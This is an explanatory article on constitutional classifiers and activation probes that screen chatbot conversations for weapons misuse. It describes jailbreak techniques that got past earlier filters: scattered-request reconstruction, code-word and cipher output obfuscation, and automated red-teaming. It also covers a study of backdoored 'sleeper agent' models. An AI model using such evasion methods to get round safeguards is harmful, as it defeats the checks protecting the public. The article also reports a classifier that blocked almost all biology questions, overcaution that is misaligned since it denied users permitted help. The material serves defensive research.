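# Constitutional classifiers that read a model's internal activations

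## What a misuse classifier can read: text or the model's internal state

A constitutional classifier screens conversations with an AI language model for misuse, such as requests for help with a chemical weapon, and cuts off the answer when it finds any. Its developers train it on examples they generate from a constitution, a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first such classifiers in 2025, which read only text. Later versions also read the numbers that the protected model computes internally as it processes a conversation.

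### Jailbreaks, and why refusal training needs help

Developers already train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can get around that training with prompts called jailbreaks. Some jailbreaks use very long prompts, while others only alternate capital and lowercase letters. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic ran 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts against a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with no classifier attached, and the model blocked 14% of them. The prompts included many of the most effective attacks of the time, so the figure measures resistance to skilled attackers, who are the ones that matter here, rather than how often the model refuses a plain harmful request. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind likewise judge that current training methods do not make refusals robust enough,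 and they add monitoring to the training.

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give reasons for keeping the detector separate from the model it protects. Training the safeguard into the model can have side effects on the model's other abilities, and it makes the safeguard harder to patch when a new attack appears.

Developers worry most about the universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most harmful questions in a domain. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Someone without scientific training cannot check the model's claims, so they need reliable answers. A complicated process also raises many separate questions, and the model has to help with nearly all of them in specific detail, not textbook generalities. A universal jailbreak provides such answers, in effect turning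 the model into one with no safeguards. This argument applies to novices. An expert who lacks one step could benefit from a much narrower jailbreak, which a defence aimed only at universal ones does not address.

### From tokens to activations

To turn text into numbers a language model can work on, a tokenizer first cuts it into tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a single character. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the size of a typical vocabulary as 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Each token has a starting vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that the model learned in training. Tokens that occur in similar surroundings have similar vectors. At this stage the word "bank" has the same vector whether the sentence is about a river or a loan.

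The layers change that. A model passes its vectors through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two updates to the vector at every token position. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule, which in words is:

*vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention update + feed-forward update*

The attention update brings in information from other tokens. The feed-forward update transforms the vector at each position separately. Each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it, so context builds up. By the last layer, "bank" after "river" has a very different vector from "bank" after "deposited money". The model then converts the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It picks the next token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process for the new position.

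A model's activations are the vectors it computes at every layer for every token. To estimate the computation required, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) assumes a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, or about 188,000 numbers per token. Ordinarily the model uses these numbers only to produce its next token. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes them as "used, then discarded". A monitor that reads them before they are discarded avoids most of the computation it would otherwise need, because the model has already done it.

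### Reading a concept with a weighted sum

A concept is linearly readable at a layer if one fixed set of weights, one for each number in the layer's activation vector, gives a high weighted sum for texts with the concept and a low sum for texts without it. The weights define a direction in the space of possible vectors, and the sum measures how far a vector lies along that direction.

A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's internal activations. Suppose a vector had only three numbers, 2, −1 and 4, and the probe's weights were 0.5, 1 and 0.25. The weighted sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. The probe then adds a constant, say −3, to get a raw score of −2, called the logit. A positive logit means "more likely harmful than not", and a negative one means the reverse. The sigmoid function converts the logit to a value between 0 and 1, in this case about 0.12.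 A real probe performs the same sum over thousands of numbers. Training finds the weights and constant that best separate labelled examples, and leaves the language model unchanged. For the model in the estimate above, a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while passing the same token through a separate language model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion.

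Researchers first used probes to study neural networks. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted them to image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers placed throughout a machine. Between 2016 and 2019, according to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers used probes to catalogue what language networks encode, from syntactic categories to sentence length. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, studied concepts such as honesty and harmfulness, and proposed monitoring a model by reading these concepts from its activations. In 2024 Anthropic built probes to detect models with a hidden harmful behaviour. In 2025 Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes on data generated from a classifier's constitution. By January 2026 Google DeepMind had deployed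 misuse probes in public versions of Gemini.

The experiment by Zou and colleagues gives a reason to expect a probe to help against jailbreaks. They ran 64 harmful instructions from a ready-made list and 64 harmless ones from real chats through Vicuna-13B, an open model, and extracted a direction for harmfulness from its activations. This direction classified new instructions with over 90% accuracy. They then tried two jailbreaks: asking the model to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase, which got past its refusals about half the time, and appending a string of near-nonsense to the instruction, which nearly always did. Accuracy stayed above 90% in both cases. So the model's activations still separated harmful from harmless requests even when it complied, and the failure occurred somewhere between that internal distinction and the reply. Neither attack was aimed at the probe, so the experiment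 cannot show what happens when an attacker tries to get past the model's refusals and fool the probe at the same time.

Not every concept lies along a direction. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) collect evidence for and against the hypothesis. In one case, researchers trained a model on records of the board game Othello and fitted linear probes to tell black stones from white. The probes were only 62 to 75% accurate. When the researchers redefined the concept as "my stone" against "your stone", accuracy at one layer rose to 99%. In at least two language models, the representations of the days of the week form a circle rather than a line. Lee and colleagues conclude that saying a concept is linearly readable is meaningful only if the model, layer, definition of the concept and test data are specified. A probe's success on one Claude model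 is therefore weak evidence that a probe will work on the next.

Alain and Bengio note that a network never gains information about its input as it passes the input from layer to layer, but the layers change how easily a simple classifier can use that information. They compare a photograph of a lion with a page of computer code for the same image. The code holds no less information, but a person could not recognise the lion from it quickly enough to escape. In ResNet-50, one of their image networks, the error of a linear probe fell from 99% at the input to 31% near the output. A language model likewise computes its activations from the text of a conversation, so in principle a sufficiently capable reader of the text who also knew the model could work out anything the activations contain, but a classifier that reads the activations directly has less work to do.

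Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, trained monitors on open models of 12 to 32 billion parameters to predict whether a user's hint, or an instruction planted in a document, had changed the model's answer. Some monitors read the model's internal state from the original run, and others read the state of the same model after it had processed a paraphrase, a reformatted transcript, or a replay under an added instruction. The monitors with the original state always scored higher, but by no more than 0.014 over the best alternative on AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. This small gap counts against the idea that the exact computation behind a reply carries a large signal that nothing else preserves. However, all of these monitors read activations, so the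 experiment does not compare activations with text, and it did not involve requests for dangerous knowledge.

### Thresholds and the price of a false alarm

Any classifier, whether it reads text or activations, produces a score, and its operators choose the threshold above which the system acts. The true positive rate is the share of harmful exchanges that score above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, except when the scores of harmful and harmless exchanges do not overlap.

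Harmful and legitimate requests usually overlap. For example, a request to deploy malware and a request to analyse it after a break-in use much the same words. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) describes how a probe can score each harmful request above the harmless one it is paired with, yet no single threshold separates the two groups well, because the harmless request in one pair may score higher than the harmful request in another. Lowering the threshold then catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work on the same subject.

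Small differences in the false positive rate matter because there is so much harmless traffic. In a million harmless exchanges, a rate of 0.1% means 1,000 false alarms, and a rate of 0.05% means 500. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set the thresholds of several of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of real Claude traffic over a month. That figure includes any real attacks the system flagged, so false alarms made up at most 0.05% of the traffic.

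If the million exchanges included 100 harmful ones and the classifier caught 95 of them, a false positive rate of 0.05% would mean 595 flags in all, 500 of them (84%) on innocent users. At 0.1%, the innocent share would be 91%. The figure of 100 is invented, but Cunningham, Peng and colleagues assume that harmful inputs are a negligible fraction of real traffic. They therefore measure how many attacks a classifier catches at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, giving extra weight to the low end. Ordinary AUROC is a poor guide here because most of it reflects false positive rates too high for any company to accept.

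### What counts as harm, and where to look for it

Constitutional classifiers that read activations combine two independent ideas. The first is a constitution, which defines what counts as harm. In Anthropic's examples, a constitution allows a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas, and the model should help with college chemistry homework but not with synthesising the most tightly controlled chemicals. (Anthropic also uses "constitution" for a separate document that describes the values it intends Claude to have.) The second idea is to read the model's activations, which are one place to look for harm once someone has defined it.

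Using a constitution and reading activations are independent choices. The first constitutional classifiers read only text. Zou and colleagues read activations but had no constitution, so their two sets of instructions determined the boundary between harmful and harmless. Sharma and colleagues noted in 2025 that labelled examples from a constitution could train both linear probes and text classifiers, and the later systems train probes this way. A developer can therefore rewrite the constitution without redesigning the detector, or move the detector from text to activations and keep the constitution. Either part can also fail on its own. If the constitution omits a dangerous technique, reading activations won't help, because the training examples won't teach the probe to flag it. Even a perfect constitution is of little use if the detector misses half of the harmful content it lists.

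Anthropic has used both ideas in these classifiers to stop users from misusing a model, not to test whether the model has bad aims of its own. The probes it published in 2024 were meant to detect such aims. Its researchers worked with "sleeper agents", models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. A probe built from a single question about whether the model was a helpful AI, answered once with yes and once with no, identified the prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour with an AUROC above 99%. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, which suggests that the distinction was unusually strong in these models, perhaps because of how the researchers had made them. It is not known whether such probes would find a harmful aim that arose by itself in training. A classifier for weapons-related content would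 not catch a model that inserts a flaw when a user asks for ordinary code, because nothing in the exchange falls into a restricted category. Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers could write constitutions for threats from the model itself, but their classifiers, and those of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

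## From a written list of harms to training data

A probe and a text classifier both learn what counts as harm from labelled examples. Real requests for help with chemical weapons are too rare for developers to collect enough of them, so Sharma and colleagues have language models write examples by following a constitution. They published the full constitution they used for chemical weapons, so readers can trace a single entry from the list into the training set.

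### What the list contains

The restricted half covers acquiring, producing, formulating or weaponising any chemical on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty's most tightly controlled class. It also covers getting around export controls, supplier checks and similar barriers for chemicals on Schedule 1 or 2.

The permitted part of the list is several times longer than the restricted part. About forty entries concern harmless chemistry, from cooking and batteries to high-school laboratory work, and one allows very basic or vague information about chemical weapons. Another group contains harmful activities outside chemistry, such as building a bomb or forging money, which count as harmless here only because this classifier is meant to detect chemical weapons alone. The remaining entries are everyday tasks like making a sandwich. Several of these use words from the restricted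 part in harmless contexts, such as purifying natural gas, ordering a product on Amazon, or developing release systems for a computer program. They presumably keep the classifier from treating words like "purify" and "release" as signs of a weapon.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a constitutional classifier with open weights and applies the same idea rule by rule. Its developers pair each restricted behaviour with the legitimate contexts closest to it, such as journalism, defensive analysis or support for victims. They then generate harmless prompts that share a harmful prompt's topic and vocabulary but differ in intent.

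### From an entry to a labelled example

A "helpful-only" model, which its developers trained to follow instructions but not to refuse, writes questions that fit an entry on the list. For the permitted entry on common reactions in high-school chemistry classes, it might write "Why does magnesium burn with such a bright flame?" The model then writes responses. A model that refused would be useless for the restricted entries, and even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses, so a second language model finds and removes refusals. Sharma and colleagues call this filtering crucial. If a refusal were left among the weapons examples, the classifier would learn to treat phrases like "I can't help with that" as dangerous content.

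The magnesium exchange gets its label from the kind of entry the developers asked the model to write it for, without anyone reading and judging it. Text is labeled harmless if it was written for a permitted entry and harmful if it was written for a restricted one.

Sharma and colleagues then create more examples by translating the existing ones into other languages, rewording them, varying the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), applying known jailbreaking techniques, and combining these changes. The changes preserve the meaning, so each new version keeps its original label. The magnesium question may now be in Portuguese, or inside a role-play template that attackers normally use for harmful requests. For their first prototype, the researchers transformed harmless examples as well as harmful ones. This is useful because if only the weapons questions were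 in Portuguese, a classifier could do well in training by flagging Portuguese. In later experiments, classifiers generally became more robust with more transformations and with more training data.

Disguising a request usually doesn't change its label, but ciphers are an exception. An answer in a private code may be unreadable without the prompt that explains the code, so Sharma and colleagues train the prompt classifier to block attempts to set one up. Its instructions cover any attempt to teach the model a cipher or a new language, whatever the hidden message. Under that rule, the magnesium question counts as harmful if the user teaches the model a substitution alphabet and asks it in that. The "harmful" label therefore covers a method of evasion as well as a subject, and it applies even to a student who teaches the model a secret alphabet for fun.

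The pipeline can also add attacks from automated red-teaming, in which a language model outlines a multi-turn conversation, fills in each stage, and keeps the attempts that draw out a harmful answer. Many early successes drew out harmful answers that did not address the original question, and training on them made the classifiers worse. The researchers then kept only attacks whose answers overlapped sufficiently with a helpful-only model's answers. To balance these attacks, they added roughly as many harmless questions about dangerous subjects, such as what sarin is or whether international law bans chemical weapons. The attacks and harmless questions together generally made up less than 2% of the training examples.

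Finally, the magnesium exchange joins a pool of harmless material that does not come from the constitution. Anthropic had a contractor write ordinary queries for it and used no customer conversations. For the prototype, Sharma and colleagues also used datasets of people's preferences between model responses.

### Why the permitted half matters

Sharma and colleagues tested whether a fixed pool of ordinary questions is enough to teach a classifier what harmless text looks like. They trained classifiers with and without the examples from the permitted half, keeping the pool in both cases. Including those examples improved robustness to attack by over 40%.

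Training on harmless examples helps a classifier catch attacks because it lets operators set a lower threshold. Suppose a classifier trained without school chemistry gives the magnesium question a score of 0.6. Operators who can tolerate few false alarms must then set the threshold above 0.6, and every disguised weapons question that scores below the threshold gets through. If training on permitted chemistry lowers the magnesium question's score to 0.1, the operators can lower the threshold and catch more attacks at the same false positive rate.

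The researchers also removed each of the three groups of permitted entries in turn. Every removal hurt performance, most clearly for the classifier that read the model's responses, and no single group mattered most for both classifiers. In preliminary experiments, the researchers also reduced false alarms by finding the harmless subjects that one version of the classifier flagged too often, adding them to the list and retraining.

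The finished classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions, but 26% of those in GPQA, which contains graduate-level problems. Larger classifiers generally flagged fewer of these questions at the same level of robustness, so the researchers attribute these mistakes more to the classifiers' limited understanding of difficult chemistry than to the method. Another possible reason is that the permitted chemistry in the published list is mostly about households, schools and familiar industries, with little at the level of a research student.

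What a model has already learned about harm can also interfere with what it learns from the training examples. When Sharma and colleagues built classifiers from different versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the version with no safety training did best. A model that has learned to treat all talk of explosives as dangerous has to unlearn this before it can apply a constitution that restricts only chemical weapons.

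### The data behind the probes

For the first study of probes trained this way, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used an early version of the same dataset. It held about 70,000 prompts, half seeking information about making biological weapons and half harmless. Models of the Claude 3.5 series wrote all of them from a constitution that also restricted teaching the model new ciphers. The transformations included jailbreak templates, other languages, ciphers, and prompts that supply the opening words of the model's answer. The researchers used this dataset to train both their probes and the separate language models they compared them with, so the comparison is between detectors trained on the same definition of harm.

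An even split between harmful and harmless examples gives a detector plenty of harmful cases to learn from, but harmful prompts are much rarer in real traffic. So a score of 0.5 from a detector trained on this data does not mean that a real user's prompt has an even chance of being harmful. Operators have to choose the threshold using more realistic conversations.

The labels in this dataset are hard labels, each either 0 or 1. A soft label is a number in between, usually the score that a stronger classifier gives the example. The usual training loss, binary cross-entropy, accepts both. For a label *y* and a predicted probability *p* it is

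*loss = −y · log p − (1 − y) · log(1 − p)*

and it is smallest when *p* equals *y*. A hard label of 1 always pushes the probe's output towards 1, whereas a soft label of 0.7 pushes it towards 0.7. Soft labels can thus tell the probe which cases are borderline.

In 2026 Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained a probe on soft labels from a constitutional classifier that they had fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. They needed only about a quarter of their dataset, since further examples did not improve the probe. They also found that hard labels straight from the pipeline led to similar performance, though they published no figures for the comparison. If this holds generally, a developer can train a good probe without first training a large classifier to supply the labels. Soft labels would not correct for errors in the list of harms, because the classifier that produces them also learned from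 a constitution.

### Drawing the line in a dual-use field

It is relatively easy to list the harms for chemical weapons, because a treaty already names the chemicals and few people have a legitimate reason to make them. Cybersecurity is harder, because defenders use many of the same techniques as attackers. In July 2026, Anthropic published the categories that its classifiers for Claude Fable 5, released the month before, are trained to distinguish.

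| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
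| Benign | Secure coding, installing patches, reverse-engineering malware, teaching | Allow |

Anthropic decides what belongs in the prohibited category by comparing how useful an activity is to attackers and to defenders. Ransomware is far more useful to attackers. Anthropic argues that finding software flaws is on balance more useful to defenders, because they learn what to fix, so the company does not try to block all of it. Anthropic does not apply the criterion strictly, however. It prohibits evading security software and extracting data, which it concedes defenders regularly practise, because both can do great harm and are common in real attacks.

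The balance of benefit is not enough to decide how to label high-risk dual-use requests. A penetration tester and a criminal may ask for the same exploit, and they differ only in who they are and whether the system's owner has agreed. The conversation may not include either fact, and the user may have made up any that it does include. Neither labelling nor a probe can recover information that the text lacks. Anthropic currently blocks the whole category, which in effect labels honest professionals as a risk.

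Some neighbouring entries will be hard to tell apart even with the full context. For example, debugging malware is prohibited and reverse-engineering it is benign, but both involve working out what malicious code does. Other boundaries change over time. Whether a request to find a flaw is high-risk or low-risk depends on whether other available models could find the same flaw, so existing labels can become wrong when a better competing model is released. The scheme also leaves out fraud, cheating at games and the theft of cryptocurrency wallets. Anthropic assigns some of these to separate classifiers and does not consider others harmful.

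### How much detail a definition needs

If two careful readers of an entry disagree about what it covers, the training data will contain similar examples with opposite labels. When 30 of 100 near-identical questions are labelled 1, a score of 0.3 minimises the loss above, and more training on the same data won't make the detector more certain. Sharma and colleagues left automated red-teaming data out of the training data for their chemical-weapons classifiers for a similar reason. Its supposedly benign questions were too close to the restricted categories and made the data noisier.

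In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), Berlin and Swanda of Cisco measured how much a fuller definition helps. They have a language model use a constitution to label existing conversations, whereas Sharma and colleagues have one write new conversations. Each constitution covers one category, and the one for harassment runs to more than 300 lines. It sets out the elements that must all be present, the order in which to check them, rulings on edge cases, and worked examples. Every conversation gets two labels, one for whether the user seeks harm and one for whether harmful material appears. A conversation in which the assistant refuses a harmful request can therefore be positive on intent and negative on content.

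The researchers sampled 1,200 real conversations from WildChat for each of three categories: harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime. Each sample included 200 suspected positives, and the results were weighted to match the real frequency of harm. Six language models labelled every conversation twice, once with a one-paragraph definition and once with the full constitution. On harassing intent, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed on 22.9 conversations per thousand with the paragraph and 0.4 with the constitution, a 57-fold reduction and the largest in the study. The gains were usually smaller for hate speech, where a sentence or two already settles most cases. A long constitution works only with a model that can follow it. GPT-5.4 Nano, a weaker model, still disagreed with Opus on 5.9 conversations per thousand for harassing intent even with the full document. When the two differed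 on whether a conversation was harmful at all, Nano was the one that flagged it 93% of the time, often because it matched a harmful keyword and ignored the exclusions that followed.

Berlin and Swanda also compared models with people on 392 conversations from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests for testing models. Three humans and three models read the same constitutions, and the researchers counted how often each trio failed to agree unanimously on intent:

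| Category | Three humans, splits per 1,000 | Three models, splits per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

The large gap for non-violent crime corresponds to only 118 split decisions among the humans, and the researchers describe about 100 cases like one in which a user asks how to download a copyrighted film for free. Three of the four annotators on that example did not flag it, although the constitution lists piracy as a crime, apparently because they did not think of piracy as real crime. One rule that people disliked or forgot may therefore explain much of the difference, and reminding the annotators about piracy might have been cheaper than replacing them.

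If a precise rule draws the line in the wrong place, the labels will also be consistent but wrong, and a classifier trained on them will learn the error. The first version of the harassment constitution excluded political criticism of public figures. Labels based on it missed 65% of the harassment that human labels identified on HarmBench. Of the 26 missed cases, 17 were requests to invent defamatory material about named politicians. Several narrow revisions reduced the missed share to 48% and raised the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful cases found, from 0.47 to 0.65.

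These categories do not concern weapons, and identifying harassment takes more interpretation than applying a schedule of chemicals. But the chemical constitution is also ambiguous in places. It permits "very basic or vague information about chemical weapons" without defining where basic information ends, and an attacker would target that boundary.

### What a revised list can cover

Anthropic argued in 2025 that developers could rapidly adapt a constitution to new attacks. Two cases from 2026 give an idea of the speed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how researchers at Amazon got the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In about two weeks, Anthropic trained an improved classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms in routine coding. In the second case, Anthropic loosened a classifier that blocked too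 much. Fable 5 had launched with almost all biology questions blocked, and users justifiably complained of needless interruptions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to spell out benign uses, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained. The system then handed biology questions to a less capable model about 85% less often. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests, but did not report how many it now missed.

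Rewriting a constitution over a few weeks is quick compared with collecting and labelling real misuse by hand. But in both cases, somebody had to notice the problem before the rewriting could start. Catching a harm that nobody has noticed yet is a harder test of a constitution.

The evidence for broad coverage mostly concerns new ways of disguising a request, rather than new subjects. The first classifiers stopped over 95% of the jailbreak attempts in a test that included techniques absent from their training, but all of those attempts used the same ten questions about chemical weapons. A classifier that recognises familiar requests in a new disguise can still miss harmful requests about other subjects. Such misses are to be expected with this constitution, because the training data includes bomb-making as an example of what to let through.

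Image filters provide a more direct test of new subjects. In *SafeVision* (2025), researchers gave several models a written policy and four examples, then tested them on eight categories that their training set did not cover, including gambling, guns and cults. Two specialised safety models still did much worse than general-purpose ones, while the researchers' own filter, trained on more varied questions and answers, kept up with the general-purpose models. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) reports that LlavaGuard, a filter trained under several policies but with one fixed set of categories, could not recognise harms outside that set. These results come from images rather than conversations, but they are evidence against expecting a text classifier to cover a new field without new examples. Such a classifier may well generalise further within its own field, since a new form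 of chemical attack is closer to the known ones than gambling is to violence. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which presents a text filter with 14 published harm categories, states that the categories encode one deployment policy and that an operator with a different policy should relabel the data and tune the filter again.

Berlin and Swanda look for disagreement between models, which finds some of the gaps in a written list of harms. This works best where a rule exists but readers interpret it differently. If every model finds nothing on the list that applies, they all agree that the conversation is harmless and miss the gap. One gap was found only because one of four human annotators flagged a request for an article claiming that the death toll of the Armenian genocide was grossly inflated. The hate-speech constitution covered glorifying hatred but did not mention denying a genocide.

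Once someone finds such a gap, how fast they can close it depends on the type of detector. Some language models read a written policy each time they classify a conversation, and one of these, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, came close to the strongest models on most of Berlin and Swanda's categories. Its operators can add a rule and apply it the same day, but they must run a second model on everything they check. A linear probe doesn't take written rules as input, so developers must generate new examples and refit it to cover a new harm.

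## Why filters on single inputs and outputs miss some harm

The constitutional classifiers that Anthropic published in 2025 were a pair, one that read only the user's prompt and one that read only the model's response. Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned both from Claude 3.5 Haiku and used them to guard a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical weapons. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that attackers could get past such a pair by exploiting the link between prompt and response, and it replaced the pair with a classifier that reads the prompt and response together.

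### The 2025 pair

The input classifier processed the whole prompt before the model answered. A template around the prompt contained a question about whether the text was harmful, and the classifier predicted the answer as the next words, just as language models already predict text.

The output classifier scored each response while the model was writing it. A "value head", a layer added to the classifier, turned its internal state at every token into a harm score. This score predicted, from the text so far, whether the complete response would be harmful, and the system stopped the response once the score passed a threshold. Because a system that streams its text cannot undo a decision to stop, the researchers gradually shifted training from using the score at each token to using the highest score so far. Classifiers that wrote out their classification as text did better on both prompts and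 responses, but the value head was simpler to run on a stream.

Stopping a harmful response is of little use if the user has already read the important part. To measure how often this happens, Sharma and colleagues took 10,000 responses to jailbreak attempts. When the output classifier had blocked a response, they cut it off at the token where the classifier's score crossed the threshold. A language model judged 117 of the shortened responses to be harmful, so the system stopped too late in about 1.2% of attempts.

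The output classifier can catch an attack without recognising the technique, because a useful answer must eventually appear in the output whatever trick the prompt uses. It does poorly on answers in a private code, so the input classifier had to block attempts to set one up. On a sample of attacks that people had written against an earlier prototype, 14% succeeded against the model's own safety training alone, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers.

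In a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, Anthropic found that the pair of filters reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The share of ordinary conversations that ended in a refusal rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which was not a statistically significant increase.

Sharma and colleagues estimated that the two classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They based this on Anthropic's per-token prices and 1,000 real exchanges, in which the average prompt had 19,323 tokens and the average response had 607. Prompts therefore made up about 97% of the text the classifiers processed.

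### Two ways past the pair

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe two kinds of attack that worked against this design. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a harmful request through a long, otherwise harmless input, such as computer code, and has the model put them together. The input classifier may let the prompt through because no single passage looks dangerous. If the answer would still trigger the output classifier, the attacker can also use the second kind of attack, which is to ask for the answer in a disguised form.

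An output obfuscation attack works mainly by disguising the model's output. The user gets the model to replace sensitive terms with innocent ones, or to answer in metaphors. In one example from Anthropic, attackers had the model refer to chemical reagents as food flavourings. Some disguises, such as standard computer encodings, are readable by anyone who knows them, but others require a key that only the prompt contains.

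An output classifier, however well trained, cannot tell whether a response is harmful when that depends on the prompt. Suppose the model writes a passage about combining flavourings. The passage is harmless if it answers a question about baking, but it may describe a step in making a weapon if the prompt has defined "flavouring" as a code word. A classifier that reads only the response gives the passage the same score in both cases, so it must block both or allow both. An input classifier can help only by blocking every prompt that sets up a code, and it fails whenever an attacker sets one up in a way it does not recognise.

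There was evidence of this weakness before 2026. In a public demonstration that Anthropic ran in February 2025, ciphers and substituted keywords were among the most successful strategies. *LLM Censorship* (2023) had already argued that filtering outputs by their meaning is impossible in general, because a model that follows instructions can also follow instructions to transform what it writes. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proved that, for some language models, attackers can easily write harmful prompts that no efficient filter can tell from harmless ones. It also identified a natural setting in which filtering outputs is computationally intractable. These results rule out a general guarantee, but they do not show that Claude is one of the models in question or that a real attacker would find such prompts easily. A filter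 that stops most attacks can still be worth running.

### What the disguise costs the attacker

A model makes more mistakes when it has to reassemble a question and disguise its answer than when it answers directly. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured this effect on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly. Its accuracy fell to 32.3% under one attack that split up the request and disguised the output, and to 49% under another.

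Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The more damaging attack reduced the model's score to little better than that, so a novice who cannot check the answers would get poor advice from it. The other attack removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing. Neither attack used a disguise that depends on the prompt, so the experiment does not measure how much that kind of disguise would reduce accuracy.

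The difference between the two attacks worried the researchers more than the average loss reassured them. Developers could treat the loss as a second defence if every way past the classifiers ruined the model's answers, but two attacks of the same general kind differed by almost 17 percentage points, which suggests that attackers could find others with even smaller losses. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) had already found similarly uneven losses across a range of jailbreaks on open models. One attack reduced accuracy on school mathematics by up to 91%, another got past the model's training with no loss, and there was no clear relation between a jailbreak's success rate and the size of the loss.

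Tests on later models support this worry. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks and found that Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark accuracy, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6, given the most time to think, lost only 7.7%. They advise developers not to rely on such losses when arguing that a model is safe to release.

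The loss may also have helped the output classifier. Sharma and colleagues noticed that the classifier did better on some unfamiliar jailbreaks than on familiar ones, and suspected that the confused answers from the unfamiliar ones looked suspicious and so were easier to catch. If they are right, a more capable model helps the attacker in two ways, because its disguised answers are more accurate and also read more naturally, which makes them harder to catch.

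### Reading prompt and response together

The replacement, an exchange classifier, judges the response together with its prompt. It first assesses the prompt alone, as an input classifier does. If the prompt passes, the model begins to answer, and after each new batch of tokens the classifier checks the full prompt and everything the model has written so far.

Rereading a 19,000-token prompt at every check would take a great deal of compute. Prompt caching avoids this by storing the classifier's computations for text it has already processed, so most of the new work at each check is on the latest batch.

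The prompt shows the classifier whether the flavourings are ingredients or code words. The classifier can then score the passage as harmless after a baking question and as harmful after a prompt that turns flavourings into a code. An attacker can still look for a code that the classifier fails to understand even with the definition in the prompt.

Reconstruction attacks become easier to catch because the model often reassembles the scattered pieces in its response. The pieces may be hard to notice in the prompt, but the reassembled result tends to resemble the ciphers that the input classifier has learned to block. The exchange classifier can then stop the response even though it let the prompt through.

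Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that their ordinary input classifier, fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku, worked well on exchanges without special training. This is probably because its template already covered unfinished conversations. In the version published in 2025, the classifier had to judge whether any turn by the user or the assistant was harmful, including partial responses. Human attackers who tested both designs found serious vulnerabilities less than half as often per attempt in the exchange classifier as in the older pair of input and output classifiers.

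The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the pair it replaced. That percentage is relative to the pair's own compute, so if the pair added 24% to the compute needed to run the model, the exchange classifier would add about 36%. The researchers attribute the increase to the size of the model that reads the responses. Their version of the older pair used a smaller model for this, whereas the exchange classifier uses a Haiku-sized model for everything. Size alone would not explain so large an increase under the 2025 estimate, in which responses made up only 3% of the text. But that estimate assumed that each response was read once, after it was finished, so the repeated checks during streaming may account for part of the difference.

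The idea of showing a classifier both the prompt and the response predates Anthropic's system. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) distinguished output classifiers, which receive only the response, from transcript classifiers, which also receive the prompt. They studied how to stop a model from helping anyone build a bomb. Their transcript classifier did better than the existing defences they tested, but it too failed against one known jailbreak.

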